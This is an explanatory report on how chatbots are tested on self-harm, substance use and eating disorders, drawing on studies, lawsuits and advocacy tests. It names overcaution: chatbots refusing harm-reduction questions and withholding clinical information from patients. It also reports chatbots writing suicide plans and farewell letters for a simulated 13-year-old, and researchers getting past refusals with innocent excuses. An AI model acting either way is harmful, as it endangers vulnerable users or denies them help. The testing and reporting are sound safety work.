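# Disclosure and independent audit of chatbot safety testing on self-harm, substance use and eating disorders

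## What is tested, who tests it and who sees the results

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. People use them for homework and recipes, and for matters they would hesitate to raise with a parent or a doctor. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health advice. Some of those conversations turn to self-harm and suicide, to drugs and alcohol, or to eating disorders. Companies test their chatbots on these three sensitive categories because a wrong answer can injure someone.

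The company that trains the model behind a chatbot is the developer, and the company that makes the chatbot available to users is the operator. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a small company may run a chatbot on a model it licenses from another company. University researchers and advocacy groups also test chatbots, usually with no more access than a paying customer has.

### The three categories and their bad answers

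*PsychoSafe* (2026), a paper on how chatbots should refuse dangerous requests, gives workable definitions of two of the categories. Its suicide and self-harm category covers suicidal thoughts, self-injury and questions about lethal means. Its substance use category covers use, misuse and dependency involving alcohol, tobacco or illegal drugs.

Test designers often classify eating disorders under self-harm. Winecoff and Klyman (2025) object to this in *From Symptoms to Systems*, which draws on interviews with 15 eating-disorder clinicians, researchers and advocates. Their example is the first safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which counted eating-disorder content only if it enabled, encouraged or endorsed intentional self-harm. The benchmark left out dieting advice and negative body image, although both are well-documented risk factors. A chatbot could do well on such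 a test and still give many of the answers that worried the interviewees.

In all three categories, a bad answer gives the user means or instructions for self-injury, drug misuse or purging; encourages the behaviour; helps the user hide it; or misses a crisis that a competent adult would have noticed.

Chatbots often both encourage harm and miss signs of a crisis. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Andrew Clark presented ten therapy and companion bots with harmful plans from fictional troubled teenagers. The bots endorsed almost a third of the plans. All ten reacted to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three did not recognise a depressed girl's veiled statement that she meant to die, and supported her in it. This was a small pilot, but a larger study found similar failures. Mock and colleagues simulated conversations between teenagers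 and 18 chatbots, and the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where they appeared.

Recognizing the crisis once may not be enough either. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 public chatbots. In each, the scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The study measured how many refusals it took for a chatbot to stop recommending help. A test that ends at the first hotline number would pass a chatbot that stops recommending help one message later.

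Concealment matters most for eating disorders, because treatment often begins with relatives' concern, and hiding the symptoms well delays it. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put questions from an online eating-disorder forum to three models whose weights are public. The models scored highest on not helping users hide symptoms and lowest on general health advice and on not encouraging disordered behaviour. A question about losing weight looks less suspicious than a request for help with hiding something, and the same reply can suit one reader and harm another. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, interviewed by Winecoff and Klyman, said the advice may match the guidelines, but "It's just wrong for this population." A clinician would ask a few questions before answering, but in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*,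 which covers eating, weight and appearance, the two chatbots tested mostly gave lists of instructions without asking for any context.

### When the refusal does the harm

A chatbot can also fail in the opposite direction, by refusing or lecturing someone who came for help. The clearest cases concern harm reduction, which is health care that tries to make drug use less dangerous for people who are not going to stop. *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* (Choo, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in July 2025 with 12 questions about equipment that lowers the risk of infection from injecting. Two models answered every question and scored 87% and 77%. The other two refused the central question and scored 22% and 18%. One of these also advised against using the protective equipment, which the researchers classed as misinformation. All four models are now old,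 so the scores are weak evidence about current products, but this type of failure is not limited to those models.

An abrupt refusal can also harm someone in distress. Users quoted in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describe scripted disclaimers and hotline messages as arbitrary and unsettling, and some took them as outright rejection.

If a company tests its chatbot by counting how many dangerous requests it refuses, a chatbot that refuses everything, including a plea for help, gets a perfect score. The remedy is to score what a reply leaves out as well as what it contains. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) does this for 60 clinical scenarios, with one scale for harm from what the model says and another for harm from what it withholds. Many of the scenarios have two versions, one asked by a patient and one by a doctor. All five models that could be compared withheld more from the patient.

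One of Gringras's cases shows how hard the scoring is. A patient who has lost access to a psychiatrist asks how to come off a prescribed sedative with the few pills that remain. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule in all five graded replies, but gave one in all five replies to a doctor. The replies to the patient still warned against stopping suddenly and listed places to get an emergency prescription, while the replies to the doctor said that so short a schedule was unsafe or lacked evidence. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether the patient was badly served. Gringras also chose scenarios in which caution and helpfulness conflict, so his rates do not apply to ordinary use.

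His finding about graders applies more widely. Under a detailed clinical protocol, 551 replies were marked as having harmful omissions, but a second AI grader using a simpler rubric found none in 87% of them. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with the AI grader about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. The fault was therefore in the rubric, and a more skilled grader using it would have missed the same kind of omissions.

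Refusal counts are also a poor way to compare models that rarely refuse. In the eating-disorder study by Wang and colleagues, the three models refused 0.04% of the time, so a refusal count would have rated them nearly the same. But when the questions came with some information about the user, the models' safety scores ranged from 68% to 83%, and all three gave some high-risk advice.

### Model, interface and app

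A test result applies to the version of the chatbot that was tested, which can be the bare model, the model reached through a programming interface (API), or the finished app. The bare model is the trained network alone. Developers can test it at any stage, but outsiders can test it only if the developer has released the weights. An API lets other software send messages to a model that runs on the company's machines. Most published research uses the API because the tester decides what instructions the model receives and can send thousands of messages cheaply. The public uses the finished app, where the operator adds its own instructions to each message (the "system prompt") and may add memory of earlier chats, filters that block certain content, and special settings for minors.

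Each layer can change the answer. When Mock and colleagues added a system prompt stating that the user was 13 to 17 and asking for extra care, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures over emotional dependence on the chatbot fell from 54% to 15%, but failures over indirect suicide risk did not change. Someone who knows only that an app has teen settings therefore cannot tell which failures those settings reduce.

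In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could rebuild a chatbot app by adding the missing pieces to the API. They sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their apps and their APIs, and accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Giving the API the apps' system prompts, as far as these had become public, reduced the typical gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore which route was more accurate.) None of the nine question sets covered the sensitive categories, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

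*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subject. It used 56 long conversations in which a simulated user showed delusional or conspiratorial thinking. GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the other direction, with the app somewhat worse. The sample is small and both models are dated, but because the gap changed direction between models, no simple correction can convert API results into results for the app. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT can switch sensitive conversations to a different, slower model. This switch matters a good deal for suicide and self-harm, and outsiders have no way to test it at scale.

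Test results also become outdated when a chatbot changes. Between August and October 2025, the GPT-5 API went from about ten times as much bad behaviour as good to roughly the reverse, under the same name. The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, had a problem with an unannounced change in 2023. Its chatbot Tessa was supposed to choose from replies that specialists had approved. Winecoff and Klyman recount that the technology supplier replaced this arrangement with a generative model without the charity's knowledge, and Tessa began to give weight-loss advice to people with eating disorders. Any earlier test of the approved replies would no longer have applied.

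### Kinds of testing

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its weaknesses before users do. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 consumer chatbots on three teenage emergencies, including suicidal thoughts and substance use. Two paediatricians, who did not know which chatbot had produced which transcript, judged that general assistants recognised the need for further care in 90% of conversations and companion products in 40%. Under California law, a general assistant may also count as a companion chatbot, which the law defines as one with human-like responses that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. Red teaming is good at showing that a failure exists but poor at showing how often users encounter it, because testers set out to provoke failures.

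A fixed question set is less inventive, but it makes comparison possible. The eating-disorder study put 97 forum questions to every model, both alone and with short invented user biographies. High-risk answers were about twice as common without the biography, and because the questions never changed, the researchers could attribute the difference to the added information. However, the result holds only for those wordings. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, found that particular cues in the phrasing of an eating-disorder question make an unsafe answer more likely. Single questions also miss what happens when the user persists, which only a multi-turn test, judging the whole conversation, can detect. In the simulated teen conversations, failures on substance misuse rose by 11.9 percentage points after the teenager pushed back against a limit.

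Monitoring after release is the only one of these methods that observes actual users, and it depends on the operator's ability to recognise a crisis. From July 2027, a 2025 California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online.

A risk assessment is a document in which the operator describes foreseeable harms, how it evaluated them and what it did about them. Test results are one part of it. According to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a June draft of that bill required operators to estimate the likelihood of harm to children at different ages and stages of development, using academic research and data from actual use. The bill has since been enacted in altered form as Adam's Law.

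In an audit, someone outside the company checks its work. Adam's Law will require operators to undergo an independent child safety audit. In a process audit, the auditor checks whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them, while in an outcome audit the auditor tests how the product behaves. A company can pass a process audit even if its chatbot would fail an outcome audit. Academics use the word "audit" more loosely. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, call their study an audit although they saw none of OpenAI's internal records.

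### Four audiences

Parents and other users need to know what a product does when someone is in danger, how often it failed in tests, and which ages and which version the tests covered. They do not need the test questions. Mock and colleagues withheld their full scenarios because some contain requests for suicide methods, and the eating-disorder researchers withheld their forum questions because they feared harming vulnerable readers.

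A regulator needs figures that every company compiles in the same way, so that it can compare companies and decide when to step in. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, proposes that companies report how often the system detected a crisis, its false positives and false negatives, the time it took to hand a user over to human help, and a record of changes to the model. False negatives, the crises the system missed, are the hardest to count because somebody has to read a sample of the conversations in which it detected nothing.

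To check such figures, an auditor needs the transcripts, scoring rules, system prompts, and records of what the system detected and how it responded. Without these, the auditor can only confirm that a company's summary is internally consistent.

Outside researchers need a way to test the real product and notice when it changes, but at present they improvise. Kirgis and colleagues had assistants copy messages into ChatGPT by hand. The team that compared APIs with apps automated this work, but warns that companies' terms of service may forbid others to do the same. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of long-term mental health support, had to model its chatbot's memory on reverse-engineered accounts of how commercial products manage theirs. The June draft of SB 1119 would have given qualified researchers anonymised, aggregated audit data, which would help them spot trends but not repeat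 a test.

For most of chatbots' short history, companies decided for themselves whether to test how their products handled self-harm, substance use and eating disorders. They published little beyond system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 began to require records. JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, reported in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. The commission still found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing of commercial chatbots.

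## Evidence from deaths, lawsuits and everyday use

Because there is so little independent testing, much of what the public knows about chatbots and suicide comes from lawsuits. Families who sue publish parts of conversations that few people outside the company would otherwise have seen. But a complaint contains only one side's account, which can go untested if the case settles or is long delayed.

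### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and California later named Adam's Law after him. Forlini (2026) writes in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the law could set a national standard.

The parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son towards suicide. They are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

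The Raines' allegations about testing concern GPT-4o, which they say OpenAI rushed to market. Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that represents the family, says they expect to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's leading researchers, quit over it. The family has not yet proved these claims to a jury.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI also objected that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and said in December that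 the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

The two accounts can both be true, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. If OpenAI's figure is correct, ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger while the conversations continued.

In February 2026 a judge joined the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI. OpenAI had supported joining the cases, and Raine's father had opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) paused all 12 until a coordinating judge took over. Lawyers described eight of the cases in the petition that led to the order, and the plaintiffs in all eight allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. Five of the eight involve deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The people who died were 16,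 17, 23, 26 and 48, so rules that protect only children would not have covered most of them.

The group had grown to 33 suits by December 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes one of the newest, over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death after the boy disclosed suicidal thoughts, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone. OpenAI had announced a safer default model about five months before those conversations. If the transcripts support the allegation, the update did not eliminate such failures, though one case cannot show whether it made them rarer.

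The main legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. The families answer that they are suing over design decisions, such as building a chatbot that encourages emotional intimacy. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The Raine case had apparently not reached a verdict or settlement.

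Eight state attorneys general made similar allegations about testing in suits filed on 14 October 2026. They accuse OpenAI of promising safety it could not support and of moving from one model release to the next with insufficient testing, and they rely partly on whistleblowers (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California's attorney general sued in November, also alleging inadequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

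Any of these lawsuits could reveal more about testing than the complaints do. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, plaintiffs can demand internal test results and question the employees who produced them. The public may still not see this evidence, because courts can seal records and a settlement can end a case before trial.

### The Character.AI cases

Character.AI is an app on which users talk to invented characters, many of them written by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of these characters. His mother sued that October, alleging that the platform had sexually and emotionally abused him and so caused his death. She also sued Google and the app's two founders.

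Other families also sued. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died in November 2023, filed their lawsuit in September 2025. They alleged that she had told a chatbot character about her suicidal thoughts and that the app had not directed her to help.

Character.AI argued in the Setzer case that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept that argument at that early stage. She let most of the mother's claims proceed, including claims that treated the app as a product, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The company settled the families' cases in early 2026 for an undisclosed sum, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*. As a result, no court decided whether a Character.AI chatbot had caused a death.

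### What a case can show

One authentic transcript of a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager is enough to prove that the company's safeguards can fail, however well the model does in tests.

Cases can also help testers decide what to test. The Raine transcripts cover a long series of conversations, which suggests a need for multi-turn tests. On the day the family sued, OpenAI conceded in a post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. By October 2025 it had built a new set of long test conversations based on scenarios in which failure was likely.

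Case records may also show what the company's systems had detected. The attorneys general who oppose the sale of Character.AI's data describe risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged. An investigator who finds such a score can ask what the company did after its system flagged that user, though the score does not prove that an employee read the chats or could have prevented a death.

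No collection of cases can show how often a chatbot fails, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended differently. Lawsuits leave out conversations that kept someone alive. Families can sue only if they find the chats, and lawyers are more likely to accept a case with long and shocking transcripts.

It is even harder to show that a chatbot caused a death, because that requires knowing what would have happened without it. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because they are in distress, so heavy use before a death would be expected even if the chatbot had no effect. The earlier suicidal thoughts that OpenAI cites don't rule out harm from the chatbot either. It could have made an existing danger worse, and its safeguards are meant to protect people already at risk. A civil court can still reach a verdict because it only has to decide whether causation is more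 likely than not, but that verdict would apply to one person and one version of the product.

### How many users are in distress

Companies hold data that could supply the missing denominator. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the shares cannot be added together.

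ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. Multiplying these figures by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people probably return from week to week.

OpenAI also found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. This figure cannot be converted into the one for users, which covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A teenager's hint about wanting to disappear might count toward the message figure but not the user figure.

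A few dozen lawsuits cannot settle whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk of suicide, because with so many users, many would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Worldwide, roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million ChatGPT users. The true rate among users is unknown, and this calculation does not show that ChatGPT is harmless.

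The estimates describe the users' condition but not how well ChatGPT answered them. OpenAI reported that its update had cut the rate of responses falling short of its own standards on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it did not give the starting rate. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad responses. Even if only 1% of those 1.2 million users received a harmful response in a week, that would be 12,000 people.

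### Why rare events are hard to count

Nobody can read every ChatGPT conversation, so estimates like these depend on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. The classifier misses some people who are at risk and flags some who are not, such as a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet*. When few people are at risk, wrongly flagging even a small share of everyone else can produce more false flags than correct ones.

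Suppose a classifier flags 0.15% of 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 users who are not at risk. Even this low error rate produces about 800,000 false alarms, so only about 400,000 of the flagged users are at risk. If the classifier finds 90% of all at-risk users, their true number is about 440,000.

In general, if *q* is the share of users flagged, *s* the share of true cases that the classifier finds and *f* the share of other users it flags by mistake, the true share *p* is

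*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The table applies this formula to the same 1.2 million flagged users. The error rates are invented for illustration.

| False alarms among users not at risk | True number if the classifier finds 90% of cases | True number if it finds 50% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.3 million | 2.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 440,000 | 800,000 |

The highest number is more than five times the lowest, although the classifier flagged the same people each time. At a rate of 1.5 false alarms per 1,000 people, all 1.2 million flags could be false alarms.

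OpenAI acknowledges the problem, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. But in its announcement it does not give either error rate or explain whether it had already corrected the estimates for such errors, so an outsider cannot tell whether 1.2 million is too high or too low.

A company can measure the classifier's errors by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations to find false alarms, and a sample of unflagged ones to find misses. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, a reader would find only about five relevant messages in every 10,000 drawn at random. The company can find misses faster by sampling more heavily from conversations that the classifier nearly flagged, then adjusting the totals to correct for this. A published estimate should include both error rates and a range. It should also name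 the version of the classifier, so that readers don't mistake a change in the classifier for a change in the users.

OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for eating disorders or substance use, and no separate figure for self-injury without suicidal intent, so its estimates cover only part of one of the three categories. The other two may be harder to measure, because millions of people ask about diets or alcohol for ordinary reasons. A classifier that flagged all of them would be useless, but one that flagged only explicit mentions of purging or addiction would miss people who hide their symptoms.

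### Incident reports

Reports of individual incidents can reveal problems that a classifier was not built to detect. A parent may notice that a chatbot has been praising a child's weight loss, and a doctor may hear about dangerous drug advice from a patient. Users, relatives, clinicians and teachers can complain to the company, to a state attorney general or to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Journalists and researchers also collect incidents in public databases. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) cites an entry on Character.AI in one such database, MIT's AI Risk Repository. From 2027, operators' annual reports under SB 243 will add some official counts in California.

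The number of reports depends heavily on how easy it is to make one. Suppose one chatbot has 200 harmful incidents a year and a report button beside every answer, and users report 10% of the incidents. A second chatbot has 1,000 incidents but accepts complaints only through a form that is hard to find, and users report 1%. The first company receives 20 reports and the second ten. A regulator who ranked the companies by reports would investigate the one with the safer chatbot, and would give both a reason to make reporting harder.

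Publicity affects the count too. The coordinated suits against OpenAI rose from 12 to 33 in ten months. The increase could reflect more harm, or more families who had read about the earlier suits and found lawyers experienced in bringing them. Incident reports are therefore best used as leads. Several similar reports justify a test that tries to reproduce the failure and measure how often it occurs.

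After a death, the user can no longer report the conversations, and relatives may not know that the chats exist or may be unable to open the account. Habib's family said they waited three months without information while Lebanese police examined his devices. The Peralta suit came almost two years after the death.

Adam's Law will require operators to keep relevant conversations for at least three years. Families in California usually have two years to sue over a wrongful death, so the records should outlast that deadline. They may not last long enough for an injured child who survives, because the time limit for a minor's own claim generally doesn't start until the child turns 18.

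With a complete record, an investigator can check whether a complaint or a company's reply quotes the chats fairly, which the two sides dispute in the Raine case. The record could also help an auditor measure how much a classifier misses, but only if the operator keeps the chats that the classifier did not flag, since these include the failures that most need study. Preserving a record does not give outsiders the right to read it.

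### What happens to the chats when a company fails

Someone also has to remain responsible for the records. Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), 42 attorneys general objected that the sale would include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats are linked to user profiles, and the data includes internet addresses and the risk scores mentioned above.

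The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company was one day old when Character.AI selected its bid, and that a judge made Character.AI name the investment firm behind the bidder, Octave Advisors. Hong (2026) found in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that this original deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer.

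Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Users may have expected otherwise. Jones recounts a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep whatever the user shared private. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on a sale of personal data. The court later ordered one, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

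The terms changed at the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The buyer is to keep the app running and will receive adult users' chat histories so that those users can keep using their accounts. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18 and associated data. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

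Excluding minors' chats from the sale protects their privacy from the new owner, but those chats are the best evidence of how the app treated children. Character.AI did not say in its announcement whether it would delete them, keep them or give them to someone else. A court could order an independent custodian to hold them and give access only to investigators and approved auditors, which would protect the children's privacy and preserve the evidence. The exclusion may also miss some children. If Character.AI relies on the age users gave when they registered, the buyer will receive the chats of children who claimed to be adults.

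## Tests by researchers posing as teenagers

Outsiders can rarely read children's chats, but they can run persona tests, in which a researcher opens an account, poses as a particular kind of user, such as a 13-year-old, and records the chatbot's answers. The researcher needs no help from the company and can test the finished app. Two advocacy groups, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and Common Sense Media, have tested ChatGPT this way several times since 2025.

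### Fake Friend

The Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Fake Friend* in August 2025. For the report, researchers opened three free ChatGPT accounts and registered each user as a 13-year-old American. "Bridget" was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, "Sophie" was fixated on losing weight, and "Brad" wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona and recorded their screens during conversations of up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused a request, they tried giving an innocent reason for it. When ChatGPT suggested a next step, they accepted if they thought it could lead to new harmful content.

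ChatGPT gave Bridget advice on injuring herself within two minutes, and wrote her a suicide plan and farewell letters within 72 minutes. Within two minutes it had also given Brad a plan for getting drunk, and within 20 it had given Sophie a dangerously restrictive diet. These times depend partly on the order of the questions, so they don't show that ChatGPT was more careful about diets than about alcohol. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. Its story, published by PBS as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), reports that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans.

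A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers also sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times. They used the version of GPT-4o closest to the one in the app.

| Category | Responses | Judged harmful | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm | 400 | 176 | 44% |
| Eating disorders | 400 | 264 | 66% |
| Substance use | 400 | 198 | 50% |
| All | 1,200 | 638 | 53% |

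Of the 638 harmful responses, 297 also suggested ways to continue the conversation, some of which encouraged the user to go further into the harmful topic.

The 53% rate of harmful advice comes from the part of the study that used the API, where the model had no account with a registered age. The only sign that the user was a child was the wording of a prompt, such as a mention of school or parents. The headline of Vilcarino's *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (2025), an article in Education Week, confuses this with the other part of the study by saying that AI gave the researchers who posed as a teen harmful advice half the time.

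The app gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts. The API gave at least one harmful answer to only 36, even though the researchers sent each prompt 20 times. CCDH suggests that the app's system prompt may have made the model more compliant. The difference may also be due to the app conversations, which already included the persona's earlier messages and the researchers' excuses.

All 638 harmful responses came from 36 of the 60 prompts. ChatGPT responded harmfully in 89% of the 720 attempts at those prompts and in none of the 480 attempts at the other 24. The overall rate of 53% therefore depends mainly on which questions CCDH chose, and 1,200 answers to 60 questions provide much less information than answers to 1,200 different questions would.

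### Choosing the prompts and grading the answers

CCDH drew on earlier research and self-harm forums to write prompts that would probe for failures, so they are not a typical sample of what teenagers ask. Some also have harmless readings, such as those about foods that relieve stress and whether picking at skin slows healing. These could distort the rate of harmful responses in either direction, since a sensible answer lowers it and an overly strict grader raises it. *Fake Friend* gives results by category but not by prompt, so readers cannot remove the doubtful prompts and recalculate.

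The researchers labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it included a warning. That definition covers a suicide plan, which a warning does not make safe. But it could also cover sound harm-reduction advice about drugs, and a warning may matter a good deal in an answer about a drug's effects.

CCDH's own researchers labelled the answers. A second researcher checked the first one's labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. CCDH does not report how often they disagreed. The group campaigns for tighter regulation of chatbots, and its researchers knew whose answers they were labelling because it tested only one company's product. By contrast, the paediatricians in the study by Brewster and colleagues did not know which chatbot had produced each transcript.

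The study also did not compare the answers with those given to an adult account or with search engine results. It therefore cannot show whether registering as a 13-year-old made any difference, or how much ChatGPT added to what a child could already find online. Some answers clearly went beyond what a search engine provides, such as a farewell letter to a particular child's parents.

OpenAI responded that some conversations start out benign and move to more sensitive topics, and that its work was ongoing. It did not say how soon it would fix the problems, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. The company's explanation fits Bridget's long conversation, but not the API results, where a single message was often enough to get a harmful response.

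### CCDH's later tests

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, CCDH sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52, according to Patient Safety Learning. This test compared the two models directly, which *Fake Friend* did not do. But the difference is only 11 answers, and chance could explain some or all of it.

GPT-4o also refused to write a fictional farewell letter to parents in this test, although ChatGPT had written such letters for Bridget using GPT-4o. This may be because Bridget's letters followed more than an hour of conversation about suicide, or because OpenAI changed the model in the meantime. OpenAI did change GPT-5. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score on the company's own test of conversations about self-harm intent rose from 0.874 for an August version to 0.933 for an October one. CCDH's GPT-5 result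 may therefore describe a version that soon became unavailable to users.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) also tested how OpenAI handles complaints by reporting 20 harmful answers to the company, and received a response to one (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). Users who never hear back have little reason to report a second incident, which makes complaint counts even less reliable.

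In November 2026 CCDH published a new test, *Safety Not Found*. It judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% once the researchers used simple techniques to get round refusals, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The 41% is down from 53% in 2025, but a different set of prompts could account for the fall, and Newsroom America does not say whether CCDH used the same ones. The rise to 82% suggests that the safeguards are weakest against a teenager who keeps trying.

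Oregon had sued OpenAI the week before, accusing it of endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. CCDH says *Fake Friend* is helping the state's case.

### Common Sense Media's ratings

Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, gives products a risk rating instead of a single failure rate. Its rating for ChatGPT was "moderate risk" for teenagers when *Fake Friend* came out. Common Sense Media (2025) raised this to "high risk" that October, even though OpenAI had introduced parental controls by then.

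In November 2025 Common Sense Media published a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab, which works on mental health technology. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that the four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still could not safely handle the full range of mental health conditions. It rated them an "unacceptable" risk for mental health support. The rating means that a harmful event is too likely and its consequences too severe, according to CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren't good for addressing teens' mental health*. Mock and colleagues likewise found that chatbots often miss indirect signs of suicide risk.

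On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm, tested ChatGPT in July and early August and ran the same prompts again after the launch. Its assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

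*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026), published in Engadget on 8 October, reported five key areas of failure. The institute's summary describes failures in parental alerts, support during a crisis, friend-like language, homework controls and the detection of minors on adult accounts. For example, when a tester told ChatGPT that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied that they didn't have to stop.

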